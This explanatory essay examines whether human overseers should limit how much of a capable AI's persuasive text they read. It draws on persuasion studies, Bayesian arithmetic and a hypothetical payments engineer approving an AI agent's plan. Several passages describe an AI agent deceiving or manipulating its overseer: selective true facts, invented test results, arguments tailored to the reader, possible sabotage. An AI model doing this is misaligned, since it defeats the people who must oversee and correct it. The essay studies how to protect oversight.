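# Should Human Overseers Refuse to Read Persuasive Content from More Capable AI?

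## What refusing to read would mean

An *overseer* is someone who must approve, reject or grade what an AI system does or says. Much of the information available to overseers is text that the same system wrote. If the system can argue as well for a bad proposal as for a good one, its arguments may make the overseer's decisions worse. One response is to limit what the overseer reads.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a payments company oversees an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent proposes replacing the service that catches duplicate charges. Its thirty-page argument includes measurements of the old service, a comparison with two other designs, and answers to likely objections. The engineer finds the argument convincing and must approve or reject the plan by the afternoon.

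She cannot simply check the case, because the agent knows the code better than she does and she might read a faulty step without recognising the fault. She could go over the measurements, but the agent took them and chose which ones to report, and she has no list of what it left out. She is left with her impression that the case is a good one. That impression is evidence for the plan only if the agent would have trouble writing an equally good-looking case for an unsound one.

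Suppose four in five of the agent's plans are sound, and the agent writes a convincing case for 95% of the sound ones. The engineer assumes that it would do so for only 10% of the unsound ones. On that assumption, finding a case convincing should raise her confidence in the plan from 80% to about 97%. But if the agent writes a convincing case for 95% of the unsound ones too, a convincing case is no evidence that the plan is sound, and her confidence should have stayed at 80%.

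By late 2026, reading AI output was ordinary office work, at least in software. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff cannot read everything their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that doing so would take half the working week even for non-technical employees. For engineering and research, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites a figure from the same study of 424 hours to read one week's output at 250 words a minute, more than twice the 168 hours in a week.

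Anthropic is an extreme case, but other companies face the same difficulty. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else. Still, users seem to think more carefully about plans than about single commands, so a persuasive argument has the most room to influence them when they review a plan.

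### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change a belief or choice through communication, by good means or bad. The usual starting point for classifying its forms is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. The paper distinguishes persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which works through irresistible incentives such as threats of violence.

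They divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives the reader relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that gives the reader a false belief.

All of these could appear in the engineer's thirty pages. A genuine log of double charges is rational persuasion. Dwelling on what the company will lose by waiting until Monday, because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, is manipulation, even if every statement is true. Reporting a test that the agent never ran is deception.

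El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI output without requiring intent, although older accounts of manipulation, including one they quote, do require it. Their definition covers text generated "in a manner likely to convince" the reader by the means just described. We can therefore ask whether an AI system's text is manipulative without first settling whether the system has intentions.

The distinction is hard to apply, as the same paper concedes. Its example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same conversation. A policy of letting good reasons through and blocking the rest needs someone who can separate the two. The engineer is poorly placed to do this, because her original difficulty was telling sound reasons from unsound ones.

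Good reasons can also lead a person to the wrong conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by sound arguments, all of them true, to give a child a nutritious meal, and who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An AI can produce the same result on purpose by choosing which true statements to include. The whole document can then fairly be described as *misrepresenting information*, even though no single sentence in it does so.

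*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from an AI safety forum, treats this kind of selection as central to the problem. It argues that a persuasive AI is better pictured as an adviser with a long record of being right than as a salesman. The adviser highlights some evidence, passes over the rest, and gives the weakest counterarguments when asked for the other side. The essay reasons from an imagined scenario in government and assumes an AI that is trying hard to plant a particular falsehood, so it gives little idea of how often this would happen. It does explain why readers might not be on their guard, since people don't readily suspect a colleague whose last forty recommendations worked out, and usually shouldn't.

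### Between reading everything and reading nothing

Refusing to read the case for a plan is different from rejecting the plan. The engineer can leave the thirty pages unopened and still approve, because the new service passed the company's own tests or because she could switch back to the old one within a minute. She does have to know what the plan is, though, and describing a plan partly overlaps with arguing for it, since the choice of words and of which alternatives to mention can influence her.

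Suppose the overseer begins by reading all of the AI's argument, as most people would. The mildest change would be to have a second AI write the strongest reply it can, and for her to read both. The formal version of this is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. An opponent helps if it finds the real flaw and she can follow the exchange afterward, but it also doubles the amount of persuasive text she reads.

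She could instead read the case along with warnings. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that follows the conversation between a person and an AI and sends the person private notes when it detects manipulation. It cannot block or alter anything. The paper contrasts this with the more common safety mechanisms, which filter a model's output or stop its actions, and explains that the warden only advises so that the decision stays with the user. But the manipulative passage still reaches her, and she has to believe the warning over the passage.

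A *filter* goes further by removing or rewriting part of the AI's text before the overseer sees it. The filter can be a person or a program, and it might delete statements that fail a fact-check or condense the thirty pages to one. From this step on, the engineer loses material and generally cannot tell what she has lost.

If the engineer reads even less of the agent's output, only a verdict is left, such as "approve" or a 3% chance of failure. The agent can still give a wrong verdict, but it can no longer argue for it, and the engineer can judge it only by how often such verdicts have been right.

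The overseer could also have a colleague or a program read the thirty pages and pass on a conclusion. Software teams already work this way for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team behind Anthropic's coding agent moved most of the reading to machines because human attention had run short. The team wants most changes to go in with at most one person involved, who may be the author. This arrangement can also keep arguments away from the person who decides, whether or not anyone intended it.

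At the far end nobody reads the case at all, and the engineer decides on evidence that the agent did not write.

The last three policies are forms of *quarantine*, which keeps an AI's arguments from the person who decides but may let someone or something else read them. Using another reader moves the problem without solving it. If the thirty pages can persuade the engineer, they may also persuade her colleague, whose conclusion will then reach her as a human's judgment.

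Any of the stricter policies has two practical problems. First, the engineer has to adopt the policy before she starts reading, because by page ten the AI's case may have persuaded her to make an exception for it. So the policy has to depend on things she can know without reading the text, such as who wrote it and how much is at stake. Second, someone who refuses to read the AI's messages can still get its claims from other sources. The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* would have heard the AI's false claim even without reading its messages, because the same claim also came from a chief of staff, a think-tank report and constituents' emails. Much of this apparent corroboration traces back to the AI.

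### Reading in training and reading in use

So far the engineer has been reading to decide. Overseers also read to grade, and a mistake in grading has different consequences.

Developers train many AI systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score a model's answers, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. If graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, but like answers that are confident and well organised, the training pushes the model toward confidence and good organisation on those questions, whether or not its answers are right. The model can learn to convince people this way without anyone intending it and without planning to deceive anyone.

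A grader's error therefore slightly changes how the model answers everyone afterwards, whereas the engineer's error gives her company one bad service and usually doesn't change the model.

Using the AI has its own danger, though, because it can adapt its text to a particular reader. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI can adjust its approach to the user's replies during a conversation, and that long interactions let it persuade in steps too small to notice. If an engineer sends the agent questions about page twelve, for example, the agent can use them to adjust its approach.

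Overseers can also leave more unread during training, which usually has no urgent deadline. A developer can have several graders assess one answer and mix in questions whose answers it already knows. It can also grade results without reading the explanations, for instance by running the code and ignoring the AI's argument for it. If no grader reads the explanations, training puts no pressure on the AI to make them convincing, but also none to make them clear or accurate, which matters if somebody will need to rely on them later.

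The engineer has a deadline and no known correct answer to check against, so any relevant facts the agent has found are useful to her now. A developer could consistently keep a model's arguments from the people who grade it while letting the people who use it read them. This separation weakens if the developer trains the model on users' approvals, because each approval then also serves as a grade.

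### The two costs

Every policy in the range trades the risk that the AI's text misleads the overseer against the risk that the overseer misses *decisive information*. Decisive information means the facts or reasons that would change a well-informed overseer's decision.

One document can contain both. Suppose page 22 reports that the old service has made a handful of double charges every night since an update in March, and lists the transaction numbers, while page 9 describes a load test that leaves out the busiest hour of the day. The engineer could check the charges against the company's records in five minutes, and they might well settle the matter. Reading the whole document would expose her to both pages, while refusing to read any of it would protect her from page 9 but leave customers being charged twice.

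Suppose the engineer faces 100 such plans and decides 80 correctly using only the company's own tests. Reading the agent's cases would correct 12 of her 20 mistakes but would also turn some of her correct decisions into wrong ones. Suppose also that a filter would preserve 9 of the 12 corrections and let through a third of the new mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any similar ones.

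| Correct decisions that the agent's text would spoil | Correct out of 100, reading nothing | Reading everything | Reading the filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 89 | 88 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| 30 | 80 | 62 | 79 |

The same filter is a slight nuisance with the first agent, well worth having with the second, and too lenient for the third. The table also gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. Wrongly approving a payment system may do far more harm than delaying a good one for a month.

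A more capable AI will have noticed more that its overseer has missed, so the overseer loses more by ignoring it. The risk of listening also grows, because the AI can make a better case for a wrong conclusion. Greater capability therefore does not by itself favour either side. The disagreement is largely about whether the loss or the risk grows faster, and for which kinds of decision.

Longer text likewise has both benefits and risks for reviewers. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers and found that the descriptions attached to proposed code changes grew 76.8% longer after the developers started using AI agents. Awan counts this as better documentation, and it may be, but it also gives reviewers more to read and more material that could sway them.

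Caution also takes time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns about AI persuasion, but it also predicts that people who distrust their AI will move more slowly than people who trust it, and will lose out to them. A company that makes its engineers work everything out from scratch may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

The two harms also differ in how easily people notice them. A bad plan that gets through usually leads to visible problems, such as an outage or a run of angry customers. The decisive fact on an unread page 22 may never come to light, because only the people who skipped it could have reported it. The Claude Code team that Wang describes tracks how often incidents occur and how often it has to undo changes, to check that reducing human review does no harm. Those rates reflect bad changes that went in, but not good changes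 that a reviewer turned down.

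## How much better AI persuades than expert humans

The risk to an overseer of reading persuasive content from an AI depends partly on how well AI systems can argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publicly recording their plans before collecting data.

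### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. Answering the same question twice can shift ratings a little, so the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from the control group, in percentage points (points on the 0–100 scale).

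The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary people recruited online. The researchers also held a three-week elimination tournament among 1,154 such people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances by vote, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, the AI systems faced canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

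| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 4.6-point lead over the debaters uses the average AI result from three experiments. Within the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points. The AI systems moved people about one and a half times as far as the debaters did, though either lead looks modest on a 100-point scale. Overseers usually have to say yes or no, so the share of people who switched sides is more relevant to them. Of the participants who began by opposing a stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

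When the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader separately, even the best, a debater at 9.9 points, was 4 points behind the AI.

AI models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an overseer's risk depends partly on which model wrote the text.

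In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity in earlier years. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI. The sums were small, and people may give away a bonus more easily than their savings.

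By contrast, a similar experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that donations did not differ between participants who discussed donating with an AI adviser, with a human adviser or with nobody. This was despite participants rating the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and the AI giving them more facts. This may be because an adviser has no target to meet, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to raise money. An agent that has written thirty pages in favour of its own plan is more like the AI fundraiser than the adviser.

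### The volume of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The AI systems answered almost at once, and their replies averaged 294 words. In the experiments on policy, the researchers prompted the AI systems to persuade by supplying information, because that strategy had worked best in earlier experiments led by Hackenburg. In those earlier experiments, conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive.

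The second experiment tried two ways of closing the gap, one of which was to train the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

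The other way was to hold the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters then fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. This somewhat supports the proposal to keep an AI's answers short, but it is hard to say how much, because the researchers changed length and speed together. Slower replies give a reader more time to think of objections, and that alone might account for part of the drop.

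The researchers counted claims with an automated system that picked out the checkable statements in a conversation and looked them up on the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when free to write as it liked and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (R² = 0.75). These figures compare group averages, so they don't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the variation in how individual readers respond. The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only 13 groups.

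The paper has other evidence that accuracy mattered little, though. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. Participants also barely noticed when a partner was unreliable. The correlation between how often a partner's claims were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

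Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular reader cares about, or readers might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. These possibilities have different consequences for oversight. Reading a long document may well help an overseer who is looking for the one point that matters, but an overseer who is impressed by length will approve whichever plan is longest.

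The engineer's agent can write far more than the AI systems in the experiments did. Those systems wrote under 2,000 words in a typical conversation of six exchanges, and thirty pages could hold several times that. Persuasion may not grow in proportion to length, since a tired reader may skim or give up. But a long report lets an AI make hundreds of claims, and the engineer could check perhaps a dozen of them in an afternoon.

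### Fading effects and rare openings

Persuasion also wears off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

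This doesn't much help someone who must decide the same afternoon, while the effect is fresh. It helps more when an approval takes months, or when someone reviews the decision later and can still reverse it.

In ordinary conversation, an AI also needs an opening to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot over several months. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. The researchers then asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and worked out how people would have voted on it. The covert arguments had moved the vote by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another group used an unaltered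 chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved the vote by 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This rarity only partly explains its weaker effect, because even users who saw its argument moved by an estimated 0.09 points on a five-point scale, against 0.49 for the open conversation. Passages mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, while the open one ran to 212 words, which fits the finding that volume matters.

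In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the striking results from experiments have not carried over outside them. The field experiment supports this claim for elections. But reading the AI's case is part of an overseer's job, and the agent does not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. The engineer's afternoon is therefore much more like the one open conversation than eight weeks of passing remarks.

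Knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them didn't protect people either. Participants in the open conversation rated it far higher on "trying to persuade" than people who had chatted about autumn did, yet they still changed their views. An overseer who recognizes that the agent is arguing for its own plan shouldn't count on this awareness to protect her.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring about an AI that slips remarks into unrelated work. The remarks had little effect, and users became slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that extra training can make a model more persuasive, so a determined developer might achieve a larger effect.

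### What differs when the reader is an overseer

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were survey-takers paid about £12 an hour. They faced no consequences for ending up with a worse opinion, and policy questions often have no answer that everyone accepts as correct. An overseer will be accountable for her decision, and she may have professional knowledge, records to check against and more than 14 minutes.

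Knowledge seems to have given the survey-takers limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 points among those who knew less. These figures measure only the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how far knowledgeable people moved in total. Someone who follows a policy debate in the news also knows it much less thoroughly than the engineer knows a payment system.

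In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to succeed, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz-takers went along with Claude 88.6% of the time and with humans 85.1% of the time. When it was the wrong answer, they went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with humans 35.4% of the time. Claude's honest arguments raised people's scores and its dishonest ones lowered them, so paying people for accuracy did not make them immune to persuasion by an AI model that is now well out of date.

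That quiz is a poor guide to oversight for two reasons. It could overstate how easily an overseer would be persuaded, because the rules forbade searching the web, which an overseer can do. It could also understate this, because the quiz-takers grew less willing to follow Claude as the questions went on. The paper attributes this change to their discovering that Claude was unreliable. Claude was misleading them about half the time, whereas an agent whose last forty recommendations worked out would give its overseer no such reason to become wary.

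Overseers also know that an AI wrote the text, whereas the survey-takers did not know what they were talking to. This knowledge may make overseers less critical. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that the researchers sometimes described as human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in objecting. The engineer has better reasons to object, since her agent will presumably revise the plan if she asks, but she may still argue less than she would with a colleague.

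Readers also differ a good deal in how easily AI persuades them. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 people through repeated conversations with AI systems on subjects such as climate change and found that most convictions held fairly steady. The people who changed more tended to trust AI more and to be more agreeable and outgoing. They also tended to have a greater "need for cognition", roughly an enjoyment of hard thinking, which an employer might well look for in an overseer.

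### Studies of professionals

There is less research on people who make judgments for a living, and some of it predates today's AI systems. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. The article also describes a trial of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

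In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied a situation closer to the engineer's. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Anthropic's coding agent on data from a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether it should expand or end an advice programme for farms. On four questions of method and on the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. One question was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The agent made the best honest case for the option it was assigned, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

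On the questions of method, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even after taking a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, some almost word for word. Like the estate agents, most left out the influence, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

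The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The agent influenced the recommendation earlier, through the choices of method. The sides it took on those four questions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An overseer who carefully weighs only the last step of an AI's argument may therefore have already been swayed by the earlier ones.

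The result is still hard to apply to a bad plan, because every option in the study was defensible. An analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake, and some may have gone along just to save effort. The study was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

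It is unclear whether greater expertise would have helped. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. In it, 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts among them more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less of the test as a result, and an overseer with a deadline may not have time to work that way.

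The analysts in the farming study also seem to have benefited a lot from the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent wrote code as well as giving opinions, so these figures don't measure how much its arguments helped. But an analyst who refused all its help to reach her own conclusion about yield per hectare would probably have produced a worse analysis.

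## Ignoring arguments one cannot check

Some people make a habit of ignoring arguments they cannot answer, and they may be right to. The best-known defence of this habit is Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was writing about books rather than AI. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges the history of the ancient world, and it seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, as did the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds.

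Reading other cranks got him out of it. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could hardly record both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. All of the arguments had convinced him, but at least some had to be wrong, so he decided that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in ancient history. He now goes by what professors of archaeology think. If somebody insists on explaining a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense without changing his mind.

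Alexander called this "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychologists' term for animals and people who stop trying because trying has never worked. He limits it to clever arguments in subjects he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

Overseers could use his test. The engineer at the payments company could ask her agent, in separate conversations, for the best case for replacing the duplicate-charge service and the best case for keeping it. If both convince her, she has learned that her conviction is weak evidence about which option is better. If only one does, she has learned less, because an agent that favours one option could write a weak case for the other.

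### The break-even point

Alexander remarks in passing that ignoring such arguments is "the correct Bayesian action". Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and for this problem it comes to:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a true claim convinces her ÷ chance that a false claim convinces her)

If false claims convince her as often as true ones, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were.

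Suppose the agent warns of a hidden flaw in the software that encrypts customers' card numbers and urges the company to replace the software this week. About 30% of such warnings are true. The agent convinces the engineer of 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Her odds that the warning is true start at 3 to 7, and being convinced multiplies them by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Her confidence should rise from 30% to 31%.

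We can score her +1 for acting on a true warning, −1 for acting on a false one and 0 for doing nothing. If she acts whenever she is convinced, she gains 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 from the true warnings and loses 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 on the false ones, an average of −0.345 per warning. If she leaves the warnings unread, she scores 0. Acting when convinced is better than not reading only if false warnings convince her less than about 41% of the time (0.285 ÷ 0.70).

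| False warnings that convince her | Chance that a convincing warning is true | Score if she acts whenever convinced | Score if she applies Bayes' rule | Score if she doesn't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | +0.215 | +0.215 | 0 |
| 41% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 31% | −0.345 | 0 | 0 |

The 41% break-even point depends on the stakes. If acting on a false warning did ten times as much harm, it would fall to about 4%. It also depends on what the overseer would do without reading, because a persuasive text does the most damage when she would otherwise have said no. In the earlier example, four in five plans were sound, so if she didn't read them she would do well to approve them all, scoring 0.60 per plan. Reading them and approving only the convincing ones scores higher as long as unsound plans convince her less than 80% of the time. Even at 95%, her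 score drops only to 0.57.

But she doesn't know which row of the table applies to her, because being convinced by a false claim feels the same as being convinced by a true one. If she believes that only 20% of false warnings convince her when the real rate is 90%, she expects to gain 0.145 per warning but loses 0.345. The real rate depends on the AI as much as on her, so it can change whenever the company installs a new model.

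The engineer can lower it by checking. Several readers of Alexander's essay thought he had given up too early. One, commenting as celandine13, wrote that as a non-specialist she cannot follow all of a biomedical paper, but she can see whether it had 15 subjects or 15,000, whether the claim needs five separate things to be true, and whether the arithmetic works. If the engineer's checks never rejected a true warning, they would have to catch about 55% of the false ones that had convinced her before it was worth acting on the rest.

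Replying to a similar objection, Alexander said that some subjects make this easier than others. Experts on evolution have written point-by-point answers to creationist arguments, including some he couldn't have answered himself without a daunting amount of work, but historians rarely bother to answer arguments like Velikovsky's. Nobody will have published a rebuttal of an agent's plan for one company's payment system. But Alexander agreed that claims one can easily test against reality are the least prone to this problem. Many claims about software can be tested this way.

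### Why more evidence shouldn't hurt

A well-known proof supports the opposite view. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good showed that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

The proof is short. Before reading, the engineer thinks doing nothing is her best option. After reading, she can still choose it, and she will switch only if another option now has a higher expected utility. So whatever the text contains, she expects to do at least as well as if she had kept her original choice, and the average over its possible contents can't be lower either. If there is any chance that the text will improve her decision, the average is higher. For example, the fourth column of the table never falls below zero.

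If Good's premises held for overseers, refusing to read would always be a mistake or at best make no difference. They often don't hold.

When false warnings convince the engineer 90% of the time, even a perfectly rational reader gains nothing from reading the warnings and loses the afternoon it takes.

Good's agent also responds to evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and is sure in advance that she will. More generally, the principle applies to anyone who is certain that, after reading, she will follow the plan that looked best beforehand. An overseer who resolved to treat a convincing warning as almost no evidence, and could trust herself to do so, would lose only time by reading it. Few people can trust themselves to do this, which is also why it is hard for jurors to disregard something they have already heard.

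The proof also assumes that the decision-maker has a definite probability for everything. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) examines decisions made without definite probabilities, where evidence can lose its value. Suppose the engineer thinks 60% of the agent's plans are sound, so approving one unread is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. She suspects that the agent may be sabotaging the company, but can't say how likely that is. An honest agent would convince her of 90% of its sound plans and 30% of its unsound ones, while a saboteur would convince her of 30% of its sound plans and 90% of its unsound ones. If a plan convinces her, the chance that it is sound is 82% with an honest agent and 33% with a saboteur. If it doesn't, the chances are 18% and 91%. If she judges each option by its worst case, she will reject the plan whether or not it convinces her and score 0,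 although she valued approving it unread at +0.20.

Finally, Good's proof assumes that the evidence doesn't react to the reader, but an AI can adapt its text to her. If the agent learns from earlier approvals what kind of argument convinces this engineer, her habit of reading and approving will raise the share of unsound plans that convince her.

### False stories that fit the facts

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) shows mathematically that even a reader who weighs the evidence carefully can prefer a false account. In its theory, the persuader offers an interpretation of facts the reader already has, without adding new ones. The reader adopts whichever interpretation makes those facts most likely.

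Their main example is an investor who knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The true chance of success has been the same throughout, and the investor starts by treating every possible chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Counting all five companies, he should put the next one's chance of success at 57%. A persuader who wants him to invest says that this time is different and only the last three companies matter, in which case the chance would be 80%.

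The false account also fits the record better, because it gives a reason why the two failures came before the three successes. The probability of this sequence is 1.7% if the chance of success never changed, as the true account holds, and 8.3% if it changed after the second failure. An investor who sees both accounts and chooses the one that fits better will therefore choose the false one.

He overlooks that the persuader chose where to divide the record after seeing it, and would have divided a different record differently. The engineer faces the same problem, because her agent has studied months of payment data and can look for the division that best suits its plan. Giving her the raw data as well may not protect her, because a longer record offers more places to divide it.

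In the theory, what a reader already knows also limits how far an argument can move him. In another example, an investor called Pat believes that 20% of mutual funds are good. After a particular fund has a year of high returns, he puts the chance that it is good at 43%, and he will invest if his estimate reaches 50%. A broker can get him to invest by reinterpreting the same returns, which raises his estimate to 57%. She can't make him certain, because she would have to claim that only good funds have high returns. High returns would then be rarer than Pat thinks they are, so he would find her claim implausible.

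Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that readers make no allowance for a persuader's motives. When they relax this and let readers demand a better fit from biased persuaders, the main results broadly survive. They also allow for persuasion that helps. A patient who cannot interpret a test result may do better with a doctor's slightly slanted explanation than with none. In their online appendix, the effect on the reader is the sum of her gain from a correct understanding and her loss when the persuader's slant replaces it. A reader who would have understood the data correctly on her own can only lose. The engineer understands some of her agent's data but not the rest, so she could gain or lose overall.

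### The case for a closed mind

Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, defends refusal with an argument that doesn't require estimating how often false arguments convince people. He makes it in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) and summarises it in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024). He counts you as open-minded toward an argument if you are willing to lower your confidence in your own view when you have spent time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't see a flaw.

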